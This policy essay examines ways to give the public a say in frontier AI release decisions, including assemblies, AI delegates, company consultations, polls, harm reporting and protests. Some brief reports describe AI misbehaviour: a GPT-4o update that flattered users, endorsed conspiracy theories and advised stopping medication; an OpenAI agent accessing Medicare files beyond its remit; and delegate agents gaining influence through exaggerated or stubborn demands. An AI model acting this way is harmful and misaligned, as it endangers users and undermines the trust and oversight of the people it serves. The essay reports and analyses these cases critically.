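This is the only one of these plans with a penalty already available, because the government can attach conditions to what it buys. But a constitution that guides a model's behaviour does not determine whether the company should release the model. OpenAI could have trained Astra on an approved constitution and still found that the model was Critical in cybersecurity. A model can also fail to follow its constitution, and the council could not remove that danger by choosing a better text.

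The sample would also leave some people out. A group that makes up 1% of the population, such as people with a particular disability, has about a 37% chance of having no members on a randomly chosen council of 100 (0.99¹⁰⁰). Selecting members to match the population on age, region and income would help only with the characteristics the organizers thought to include. People in other countries would have no seats, although many would use models trained on the council's choices.

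### A citizens' track at the UN

Governments dominate the UN's new AI bodies, and campaigners want a citizens' track that would let the public take part directly. The idea grew out of an older campaign for a permanent global citizens' assembly. In 2024, Landemore supported plans to launch the assembly at that September's Summit of the Future and hoped it would become a lasting part of AI governance.

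Six months after the summit, Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, described the assembly as still being set up, with climate change as its first subject. They argue that it could involve and educate millions of people beyond the few hundred who might attend.

A citizens' track would let residents of a dictatorship speak without going through their government. Like the Global Dialogue, it could not stop a release. Its best use would be to put public views on record before governments negotiate binding rules for companies.

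### Delegates made of software

An AI delegate is an AI agent that interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a discussion. Delegates could take part in far more debates than any human has time for. A company might also let them see confidential evidence that it would not show to thousands of strangers.

The most detailed test so far comes from researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, November 2026) reports a study in which 746 people in the United States compared three ways of making a policy. Each person tried all three in random order, each time dividing a budget among four priorities for one of six AI safety topics. For AI and privacy, these priorities included limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data.

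- **Direct discussion:** the participant debated with four AI agents that played other people.
- **Delegate:** an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the debate.
- **Single AI:** one model interviewed the participant, read four invented interviews and wrote the policy alone.

In each debate, a separate AI agent drafted the policy and revised it as the discussion went on.

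People rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the delegate and 6.1 for the single AI, which amounts to an intelligent questionnaire. The paper's summary gives a more favourable result, that delegates closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure comes from a longer satisfaction questionnaire. On the ten-point scale, delegates closed only a little over half the gap. They did better on fairness, where their ratings did not differ significantly from those for direct discussion.

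Most participants agreed that their delegate had represented them accurately, but one felt that the agent had been "steamrolled", and another complained of having no agency after a short interview. People changed their own views slightly more when they debated in person, by an average of 15.4 percentage points of the budget compared with 13.9. This matters because supporters of deliberation expect people to learn from each other as well as to state what they already think.

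The study did not compare delegates with a meeting of humans, since everyone else in the direct discussion was an AI. When the researchers asked about a discussion with other people, participants were evenly split between that and a delegate. The participants came from an online survey panel, and their budgets had no consequences.

### Who gets their way when agents argue?

In a separate experiment without human participants, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 debates among agents representing simulated people and varied the agents' instructions. They measured influence by comparing the budget each simulated person wanted with the one the group adopted. For example, if someone wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four priorities, and the group chose 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 100 − 20, or 80 points.

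Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Speaking later in a round and asking for specific numbers also increased their influence, as did exaggerated demands, though less than honest ones. An instruction to argue more analytically made no significant difference. Influence also depended on the underlying model, with agents running on Claude Opus 5 gaining the most and those on Mistral Large the least.

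These findings are a problem for any decision with money at stake. A company that wanted an early release could give its supporters carefully written instructions for their delegates, while a nurse who accepted the default settings would lose influence without knowing why. If everyone told their agents to be stubborn, the advantage might disappear, but deliberation would lose much of its purpose. In the human study, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried about manipulation. The researchers suggest limiting the number of turns each agent gets, but they have not tested this.

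In an earlier set of 1,000 simulated debates, agents had to write rules for swarms of AI agents. They agreed so readily that every debate ended at the first opportunity, so the researchers switched to budgets. A debate over whether to release a dangerous model should be harder to settle than those debates were.

Low, Duys and colleagues' *HABERMOLT* (2026) is a public website that uses delegates outside the laboratory. Each user's agent interviews them, keeps a written memory of their views and joins debates while they are away. The agents propose and rank joint statements, and the site combines the rankings to pick a winner. By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 debates among 159 agents.

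Agents wrote more similar opinions when they worked from memory than when they first interviewed their users about the topic. The average similarity was 0.745 from memory and 0.649 after an interview, on a scale where 1 is identical. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. A longer memory did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that an agent with little information relies on the model's default patterns.

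Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a joint statement. The statements the agents recognized as closest to their users' views tended to be vague, and the most specific statements lost the agents' support. For example, "Companies should release models responsibly" might satisfy nearly everyone, but it would be useless to OpenAI's board. The board could use a statement that OpenAI must wait 30 days after classing a model as Critical, though some people would reject it.

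Users can correct what an agent writes in their name. Of 91 people who had submitted opinions through the site's own agents, only eight had made a correction. Perhaps the rest were content, but many may never have read what their agent wrote. A correction changes only what the agent writes in future, so any misrepresentation in earlier debates stays there until the user finds it.

### Speaking for someone who cannot be interviewed

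None of these proposals reserves a place for someone to speak for people not yet born, and no detailed plan appears to exist for giving a guardian of future people a role in AI releases. An AI delegate for them would lack almost everything that makes a delegate trustworthy, although it would be easy to add one to a debate, since the researchers created thousands of simulated people for their experiments.

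A delegate gets its authority from the interview and from the person's ability to correct it afterwards, neither of which is possible for people born in 2090. An agent speaking for them would have to invent their views, and the Habermolt results suggest that these would come largely from the model. Whoever wrote the agent's instructions would also decide whether it emphasised the desire for new medicines or the fear of losing control. Anthis and colleagues state that even their simulated Americans, which are based on real population statistics, are not meant to forecast behaviour accurately.

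The same difficulty arises for some people alive today, such as infants and people without internet access. Sending a human interviewer solves it for many of them, and a parent can speak for an infant.

An agent could have a more modest role in representing future people. Anthis and colleagues note that it could represent a viewpoint instead of an individual. For example, it could be told to ask throughout a debate whether a release would leave later citizens less able to govern themselves, which resembles the standard that Thompson would give his democratic trustees. The agent should not have a vote. It would remind the humans to consider this question, and they could judge its arguments on their merits without assuming that it knew what people in 2090 wanted.

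Even when an AI agent can interview the living person it represents, its judgement affects how it presents their views. Participants at a workshop described in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* warned that an AI interviewer gains power by deciding what to ask, what to remember and how to convey it. If OpenAI supplied the interviewer for a debate on releasing an OpenAI model, the company would have influence over the case against the release.

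### Twenty-seven days

OpenAI warned the public about GPT-6 Astra on 7 August 2026 and began the rollout 27 days later, on 3 September. Whether any of these models of representation could have affected the launch depends largely on whether it was already in place.

| Model | If it had existed on 7 August | If someone had started it on 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| Global assembly as witness | Could have reported on whether OpenAI kept to its training pauses | Too late to recruit and brief people worldwide |
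| Three-tier consultation | Could have supplied agreed limits on what AI may do | Could have surveyed chatbot users; a draft takes months |
| Assembly on or beside the board | Could have heard secret evidence and advised or voted | Too late |
| Council on constitutions | Could have reviewed how Astra should behave, but not the release | Too late; the briefing alone takes three months |
| UN citizens' track | Could have given an opinion, if it was in session | Too late |
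| AI delegates | Could have debated the release within days | Perhaps, but nobody has tested delegates on such a decision |

An assembly that relied on public information would have had only the last two of the 27 days to respond to OpenAI's case for the launch. To use all 27, its members would have needed access to test results as they came in, and would have had to keep them secret.

In that time, a global assembly of the kind Landemore and Tang want could have used reports from independent evaluators to tell OpenAI's rivals whether the company had really paused training and whether it had met its own conditions for resuming. The assembly would still have had no say over the launch.

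AI delegates are fast enough for release decisions, and their greatest advantage seems to be that they could examine secret evidence. A delegate could study a dangerous flaw that OpenAI would never describe to the public. But the person it represents could not check how it had used that evidence. If it reported that it had supported the release for reasons it could not disclose, its user would be in much the same position as someone reading OpenAI's own summary.

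### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Citizens can have a say over releases without judging each model. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) distinguishes four tasks that people tend to lump together. Assemblies are well suited to deciding what society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing later whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical problem, which requires speed, expertise and sometimes dangerous information. Choosing an emergency response falls in between, so Xiyue proposes that an assembly set limits in advance and that officials act quickly within them.

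For Astra, an assembly could have met in spring 2026 and decided, for example, how much risk of a self-spreading cyberattack to tolerate in return for better defences, and who had to confirm OpenAI's findings. In August, OpenAI's staff and outside testers would have measured the model against those limits. After the launch, the assembly could have examined whether OpenAI had kept within the limits, and changed them for the next model if they had proved too loose or too strict.

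This division of labour is the most practical idea considered here, but setting limits and testing for them are hard to separate. An assembly might say that the chance of a catastrophic attack must stay below one in a million, but no test could establish whether Astra met that limit. Someone would have to translate it into something measurable, such as a score on a hacking test, and that would involve further choices about risk. If OpenAI's staff made those choices alone, they would regain much of the power the assembly was supposed to have. An assembly would do better to set rules that people can check, for example that an outside body must confirm the safeguards, or that a Critical model can't go on sale while two evaluators disagree about it.

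An assembly could also change the release timetable. Companies choose their own launch dates, and no technical constraint required OpenAI to release Astra after 27 days. A rule could require 60 days between a Critical classification and a public release, with an exception for customers who urgently need the model to defend hospitals or power stations. An assembly is well placed to weigh the downsides of making everyone else wait.

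### Expertise, capture and enforcement

Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) offers a precedent from 1976 that bears on the common doubt that a randomly chosen group could understand frontier AI well enough to set even general rules. That year, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different species. The mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, feared a plague, and the city set up a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board allowed the research under safeguards much like those scientists had recommended at a conference the year before.

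The residents took months to reach the scientists' conclusion, but in doing so the people who would live near the laboratory tested it for themselves. Many biotechnology companies later moved to the city, partly because its rules were clear. The residents could also hear scientists argue both sides in public, which would be harder for an AI assembly if most of the people who understood a model worked for the company that built it.

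That dependence makes capture a danger. Lobbyists can't know whom a lottery will pick, so an assembly is better protected from them than a parliament is. But once members are chosen, anyone who controls what they read can steer them. Frazier would have experts from government and industry compile the council's training materials, and the first tier of Landemore's consultation would run on the companies' own chatbots. Critics of the companies would need the right to prepare part of the evidence, and members would need money to hire their own advisers.

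Members chosen by lot also cannot be voted out. *Can We Save Democracy?*, a review in The Nation of Landemore's book on replacing elected politicians, accuses her of "wringing the democracy out of" the democratic idea. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that AI governance must be representative, transparent and accountable. A lottery does well on representation but badly on accountability. The criticism applies less to an assembly that sets limits for AI companies than to one that replaces a parliament, because elected legislators could still overrule the former.

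The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* raises the concern that research on AI and democracy concentrates on temporary groups chosen by lot and neglects the lasting publics that shape how people act together. A trade union or a patients' association, for example, can keep track of a company's promises and continue to press the company after a citizens' assembly has disbanded. One answer is to let such organizations give evidence to the assembly and then hold companies to its recommendations.

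Nearly all the plans are weakest on enforcement. Losing contracts is a real threat to a company that sells to the US government, and a vote on the board would bind the company directly, but the other plans rely on embarrassment. A careful assembly's verdict might sway legislators or investors, yet OpenAI could have ignored one and launched Astra on the same day. A law requiring companies to respond publicly to an assembly's recommendations would be a modest start. A stronger law would require them to follow the limits the assembly sets.

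### Local or global?

Local assemblies are easier to organize and can deal with harm that people recognize. According to Tang, Taiwan holds assemblies for each category of AI risk, which draw on people harmed by those systems and work out the conditions on which such systems may enter the country. A victim of online fraud knows things about it that a random resident of another continent does not. The members also share a language and a government that can act on what they say.

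Cambridge's review board also benefited from the city's control over what Harvard built there. Few places have such control over a frontier model. A city can refuse permission for a data centre, but its residents can still be attacked by people using a model that runs elsewhere. *Democratic AI is Possible (2024)* lists jurisdictional arbitrage, in which companies exploit differences in rules between places, among the reasons existing institutions struggle to govern AI.

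A global assembly better matches the geographic reach of the danger, but with 1,000 members it would have only one for every 8 million people, and a country the size of Iceland would usually have none. Translation and travel would make it slow. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* points to some encouraging experience at a smaller scale, in which ten European panels brought together about 2,000 randomly selected people from across the EU. It proposes several juries working in parallel, including one on safety review, which could reconvene quickly when something changed. Standing juries like these would answer much of the objection about speed, provided someone kept them informed between meetings.

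National and global assemblies can do different jobs. A national assembly in the United States could set limits that American law then imposed on OpenAI. People elsewhere would benefit from the same safeguards without having chosen them, but the assembly would lack the standing to speak for them. A global assembly could tell the Americans where those limits seemed too loose to people in Lagos or Dhaka, who would suffer from an attack but had no vote on the law. It would lack the power to enforce its views.

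## What has public consultation on AI changed?

The assemblies and AI delegates proposed for frontier AI are mostly still plans, but AI companies have been consulting the public since 2023. Most of these consultations were about how a model should behave once people are using it. Universities have run others about public policy. No company appears to have asked the public whether or when to release a frontier model.

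### Rules for a model's behaviour

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, asked Americans to help write a constitution for a language model. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey firm recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and region. The organizers screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.

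Participants voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes they could add their own, and together they submitted 1,127. The organizers removed duplicates, nonsense and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275. The rejected statements included one saying that the AI should report illegal activity, which their model could not do.

Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other that did. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would have scored 0.72, just below the cutoff of 0.723. One supported by 99% of one group and 50% of the other would have scored only about 0.5, so the larger group could not pass a rule that only half of the smaller group supported.

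*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) nevertheless describes the process as a kind of majority rule. This description is reasonable for small minorities, because a few dozen people with a shared problem would not have formed their own voting group.

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one based on public input and one written by the company. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public's version emphasized objectivity and making answers usable for people with disabilities more. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other model in all nine social categories of a standard test, and did about as well in language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. These results are encouraging, but they come from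 a single pair of models, and Huang and colleagues could not directly measure how closely either one followed its constitution.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle on respect for disability rights to the model's constitution and credited this research as the source. But it did not make public input a routine part of writing the constitution. Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the version published in January 2026, with help from the model and a few outside experts.

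OpenAI also started a programme in 2023, called Democratic Inputs to AI. It chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to build prototypes for collecting the public's views. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have supported.

OpenAI's later work had a more definite result. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and ranked four possible responses to each prompt.

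The aim was to test OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Spec, so participants did not have to read it. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec matched public opinion, because OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on data about human preferences.

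Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They also weighed risks that participants had not considered, such as mass political persuasion. Such risks are a legitimate reason to depart from what people said they wanted. However, nobody asked the participants afterwards whether the final wording was what they had meant, or whether knowing about those risks would have changed their minds. OpenAI published the data, so outsiders can look for patterns its researchers missed.

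### Asking people what they want from AI

Meta's Community Forums use deliberative polling, in which organizers survey a sample of the public about a subject, have them discuss it in small groups, and then survey them again. Meta first tried this on a large scale in 2022, when nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality.

Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in the forum in October 2023. They met online for two sessions, one on how chatbots should give advice and one on how chatbots should interact with people, according to Democracy Technologies. Social Media Today reports that a majority of participants in each country thought AI had had a positive impact.

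Meta then consulted people about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes discussions with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, who broadly supported personalized AI within limits. In November 2025, Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in asking 503 people in India and the United States where agents would be most useful (Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*).

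Meta says the 2023 forum helped shape some of its most basic design choices for AI products. Outsiders can't confirm this, because they can't tell what the company would have built without the forum. The questions also limited what participants could change. One guiding question in 2024 was how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which assumed that agents should provide them.

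Kris Rose worked on the forums at Meta and still supports public consultation. But in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Rose writes that people saw many of the early efforts across the field as "nice to have", which made it easy to keep them separate from the main work of governance.

Anthropic's largest consultation gave up group discussion to reach far more people. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked participants what AI would do for them if they could "wave a magic wand", and whether anyone could develop AI in a way that conflicted with their values.

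The most common hope (19%) was to do better and more meaningful work. The most common worries were that AI would be unreliable (27%), damage jobs and the economy (22%) or reduce people's control over their lives (22%). About 15% worried about weak regulation or oversight, and 7% about extinction or losing control of AI. Nearly 12% complained that AI was already too restricted. A company could therefore cite these interviews to support either more caution or less.

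Anthropic responded mainly with more research. It announced a study of how Claude affects users' wellbeing over time, and said the worries about jobs were helping it design further studies. It has also said that the interviews help shape how it builds Claude. This is plausible, but their influence is hard to trace to a particular feature.

### Advice to governments

EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, organized an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses and that 734 people answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing to give up four days. The organizers chose 40 of them by a lottery weighted to favour people from groups with too few volunteers. The weighting probably lowered the share of people with a university-level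 education, which was 49% among the volunteers and 37.5% among those who took part.

The 40 participants met over two weekends, heard from experts and two members of the national parliament, and agreed on 20 proposals. They wanted a federal office for AI, a task force against AI-assisted cybercrime, an independent body to audit ethical practice, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI caused lasting job losses. They also urged limits on AI systems' power to make decisions on their own. They did not propose requiring companies to get permission before releasing a model, though an audit body could eventually take on that role.

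In an exit survey, participants rated the organizers highly for neutrality and reported a more favourable view of AI than before. They had also asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL among the possible recipients. They may well have come to value research after four days of learning from researchers, without anyone steering them. But an assembly judging AI companies would need a host with less at stake in its conclusions.

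EPFL's report mentions no promise by the Swiss government to respond. The organizers planned to publicize the proposals and look for ways to bring them into later debates. The assembly's effect therefore depends on whether politicians choose to take up its ideas. Ireland's citizens' assemblies started in a stronger position because parliament had asked for their advice.

Even an existing law can be repealed after the public is consulted on it. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's AI Act, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The law covered algorithms that make decisions about people, not generative AI. Colorado has since repealed and replaced it, as Rose notes.

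### Whether and when to release

In the exercises above, people gave their views on chatbots, agents and laws, but not on a pending launch. To consult people about a release, a company would have to show them the model's test results and ask whether to launch, delay or cancel it.

The closest case was unplanned and came after a release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes how users complained online that the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not recognized the problem before the launch, and it withdrew the update about a week after releasing it.

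The episode is better evidence that companies can learn from the public than that the public has a say in their decisions. Users had real influence over whether OpenAI kept that version in use, but they got it by complaining widely on social media, and only after the model had given people dangerous advice. OpenAI was also free to ignore them.

### What polls can and cannot authorize

Polls reach people who have never used a chatbot. Between 1 November and 11 December 2025, the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) reports the answers to a question about what should happen to ensure that AI is developed in humanity's interest. People could choose three options from a list:

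- 47% chose holding AI companies legally liable for harm.
- 44% chose putting safety before growth.
- 29% chose independent watchdogs with real power.
- 27% chose slowing AI development for safety.

The other 73% did not necessarily oppose slowing down, because many may have liked the idea but preferred three others. Hendrix, cited earlier, reported several polls in which most Americans thought AI was moving too fast. These results are compatible, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still believe that lawsuits would do more good than a slowdown.

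The Swiss survey shows the same effect within one group of people. In it, 63% said they were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. But when asked to choose at most two priorities for Swiss policy, only about 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI. (The 40% is calculated from EPFL's figure of 21.3% of all answers, with an average of nearly 1.9 answers per person.) Campaigners could accurately quote the 63% figure, and companies the 40% figure.

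A poll can still refute a claim about what the public wants. In Anthropic's survey, only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, so a company could not credibly say that Americans were content to leave those decisions to it. But only 20% trusted the federal government, so the poll does not establish who should decide instead. Even so, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, which suggests that people can want regulation without much confidence in the regulator.

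No poll of this kind could have authorized or forbidden the launch of GPT-6 Astra. The respondents had not seen any test results, and an option to slow AI "for safety" does not specify how long the delay would last or what people would lose by it. In the same survey, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. Some of them might have accepted a two-month delay but not a ten-year one. The survey also predates the Hugging Face break-in and covered only Americans.

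Anthropic paid for the survey and decided what to ask. When it announced the results, it linked them to its own policy proposals, including one that would let the government block or recall dangerous models. YouGov's sampling makes the numbers credible, but a different sponsor might have offered respondents other remedies, such as a ban on the most capable models.

### Who was missing

People who do not use AI were often excluded by design. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project screened out people unfamiliar with AI, and the interviews with Claude were open only to account holders. Non-users may know less about chatbots, but they have experience of living with other people's use of AI. The Swiss and YouGov surveys did include them, so it is possible to reach them.

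People in poorer countries took part in larger numbers than in most technology policy, but their share of participants was still far below their share of the world's population. About 2,000 of Anthropic's 80,508 interviews (2.5%) came from sub-Saharan Africa, which has roughly 15% of the world's people. About 23,000 (29%) came from North America, which has about 5%. The African respondents were also unusual in having a Claude account. They were about twice as likely as North Americans to express no concern about AI, but this is weak evidence of what farmers who have never used it think.

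All five countries in Meta's 2024 forum were outside the rich West. OpenAI's study included people in India, Kenya and South Africa, though its English requirement probably favoured the better educated. Neither company asked these participants how much risk they would accept from a model going on sale in their country.

None of these exercises is known to have asked anyone to speak for future people. An organizer could easily have asked a few members of the Swiss assembly to argue as people living in 2090, much as participants did in the Japanese experiments that Setälä describes. Participants could still raise long-term dangers without such a role, and some of Anthropic's interviewees did. But most talked about their own work, children and health when the interviewer asked what AI could do for them.

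### Participation-washing

Critics use the term *participation-washing* for consultation that makes a decision look democratic without changing who controls it. A company can do this in good faith. It may ask the public how a chatbot should talk to people, act on the answers, and gain a reputation for listening, without ever offering anyone a say in the launch. The danger is greatest when the company responds to criticism of its releases by citing a consultation about the chatbot's behaviour.

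Huang and colleagues draw a related distinction between inclusion and participation. Developers have included millions of people in language models by training on their writing, but those people had no say in what the models became. Interviewing them about their hopes adds more of their words to the process, but whether they gain any influence depends on what the company does with the interviews.

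One way to recognize participation-washing is to check whether the organizer has explained which requests it refused. OpenAI did fairly well on this in its 2025 study, where it acknowledged turning down some changes and discussed its reasons. Anthropic promised its interviewees little, but it was honest with them that it would use their answers for research and might publish them.

Supporters of consultation reply that advice can improve a decision even if it isn't binding and the process isn't democratic. The public constitution produced a less biased model. When OpenAI's researchers read what participants had written, they recognized that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the company's automated method had missed.

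Rose argues more broadly that the public should set values and priorities while experts work out how to put them into practice. Rose also expects consultation to rebuild trust, and cites Audrey Tang's account of Taiwan, where trust in government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as officials gave citizens new ways to take part. A new party came to power in those years and the country handled the start of the pandemic well, so public participation can explain only some of the rise. The Behavioural Insights Team, which helped run Meta's forums, says they produced concrete recommendations that a company could act on. As Meta's partner, it has an interest in saying so, but the OpenAI study supports the same conclusion.

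This reply is convincing for decisions about a model's behaviour, where a company can test a suggestion and reverse it if it turns out badly. It is less convincing for people exposed to a dangerous launch. They have a claim to be heard before the release and to get a reasoned answer, and a politer or less biased chatbot does not satisfy that claim. Advisory consultation could partly satisfy it if a company asked about the launch itself and published its reasons for going ahead.

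### Pooling reports of harm

Dai and colleagues propose a more systematic way to learn from complaints like those about GPT-4o, which they call *aggregated individual reporting*. It has three steps:

1. People affected by a particular AI system report specific experiences that they think were harmful.
2. An administrator combines the reports over time and looks for patterns.
3. When a pattern reaches a level that calls for action, the administrator acts on it.

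Their model is the American system for reporting vaccine side effects. One case of heart inflammation proves very little, but when reports of it became unusually frequent after Covid-19 vaccination, officials knew what to investigate.

Suppose that 40 hospitals use the same AI program to write up doctors' appointments, and each notices one mistake about when a patient should take a drug. Each hospital might attribute the mistake to chance. Someone who received all 40 reports would suspect a fault in the program and could warn every hospital that used it.

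Social media did this job for GPT-4o because the problem was widespread and often funny enough to share. A fault that affected only people with a rare illness might never attract attention. Existing databases of AI incidents do not solve this, because they mostly collect news stories about many different systems. Schemes that reward people for finding flaws usually deal with each flaw separately. Dai and colleagues know of no public system for AI in mainstream use that meets their definition.

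The choice of who runs the reporting system would matter a great deal. It could be the company that makes the model, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a government agency or non-profit. In the example for ChatGPT, OpenAI runs the system. That would be quick to set up, but OpenAI would be judging complaints about its own product, and only users could report. An outside body could accept reports from anyone in any country and publish its findings even if the company objected.

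People can report harm only if they notice it and can connect it to an AI system. When an OpenAI agent opened some Australians' Medicare files, those people did not know for months, and a hacker's victims seldom learn which model the hacker used. Slow damage, such as a gradual loss of control over AI, might not produce a clear complaint from anyone, and reporting does not help against extinction.

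When people can see the harm a model does, pooling their reports could give them some power over its release. A law could require a company to suspend a model when reports of serious harm passed an agreed level, so that withdrawing it no longer depended on the company's goodwill. This would work only for models that the company still controls. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update because the model ran on the company's own servers, but a developer that lets people download a model cannot take back their copies.

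## What has protest changed?

People who cannot turn to a regulator, court or company procedure can still protest outside a developer's office before a launch, but nobody has to respond. Since 2025, campaigners have used hunger strikes, marches, blockades and open letters against the leading AI companies. There is no good evidence that any of these delayed the release of a frontier model, although local campaigns have stopped or changed some AI data centres.

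### Can protesters speak for anyone else?

Protesters need no mandate to say that they do not accept a risk to their own lives, but speaking for others is harder to justify. On 14 November 2026, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who founded the group Stop the AI Race, told a crowd outside OpenAI's San Francisco office that he wanted his niece Sophia to have a future, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. On Saward's account of representation, Trazzi was claiming to represent Sophia. She can reject that claim when she is older, but people born in 2090 could not reject a similar claim in time to affect today's release decisions.

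Byskov and Hyams would ask whether someone who speaks for future people is really committed to them. Protest is better evidence of commitment than a speech, because going without food or getting arrested is a hardship. But sincere people can be wrong about what later generations would want, and those generations have not authorized a hunger striker to speak for them any more than they have a company trustee.

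How well a protest represents affected people also depends on what it demands. People who favour a release can argue for it at a public hearing, but protesters who demand a freeze on AI take a side against patients who hope it will produce a cure. The nonprofit Irreplaceable, which organized a national walkout in October, asked for a freeze so that the public and Congress could set rules, so it was partly seeking a say for the public and partly taking a position on what should happen in the meantime.

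Some of Irreplaceable's allies can claim to represent more people than attended. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United, a trade union, as a partner. Unlike a crowd, a union has members who can vote out its leaders. But nurses join a union mainly for its work on pay and conditions, so electing its leaders gives them only a weak mandate to speak on superintelligence.

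### From hunger strikes to marches

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the group Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office, calling on the company to stop developing more powerful AI. Trazzi began another a few days later outside Google DeepMind in London. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise that DeepMind would stop if the other leading companies did. Both companies continued developing more powerful AI.

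Trazzi took much the same demand to San Francisco on 21 March 2026, when marchers walked from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI. In *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026), he said that a pause could be enforced once everyone had agreed to it. A larger march on 11 July went from OpenAI to Anthropic and DeepMind. Photographs in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) show a banner reading "AI is not inevitable". Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* describes a crowd of students, AI professionals and longtime residents. Financial Express (2026) adds that some were protesting about rents, job losses or the environment.

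The march of 17 September took place on the last day of Dreamforce, a technology conference, as Torrez (2026) notes in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. Altman and Amodei were among the speakers. According to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, the marchers urged the two companies' employees to quit, then went to City Hall and asked the mayor to declare a local AI emergency. A declaration might have drawn attention, but a city has little power over a model that people can use from anywhere.

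Irreplaceable's walkout on 20 October was much broader. Climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions had founded the organization, which launched only in August (KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026)). In Colorado, students complained about classmates using AI to cheat and about the job market for programmers (Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*). In Boston, the president of a teachers' union called for "schools, not screens" (Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House* (2026)).

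On 14 November, Stop the AI Race and its partners held rallies in about 20 cities, five days before President Trump was to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA* gives the planned route in Paris, from the American embassy to a point near the Chinese one and on to the Trocadéro, where the UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

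Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November drew two rallies at its headquarters. The first included former Anthropic and OpenAI researchers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Stop AI then blocked the entrance, and police arrested four people, including Reichstadter. UA.News' *Protests against Anthropic held in the US after record IPO*, citing the *Guardian*, reports a third protest outside the Nasdaq in New York.

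| Date in 2026 | Main demand | Reported attendance |
|---|---|---|
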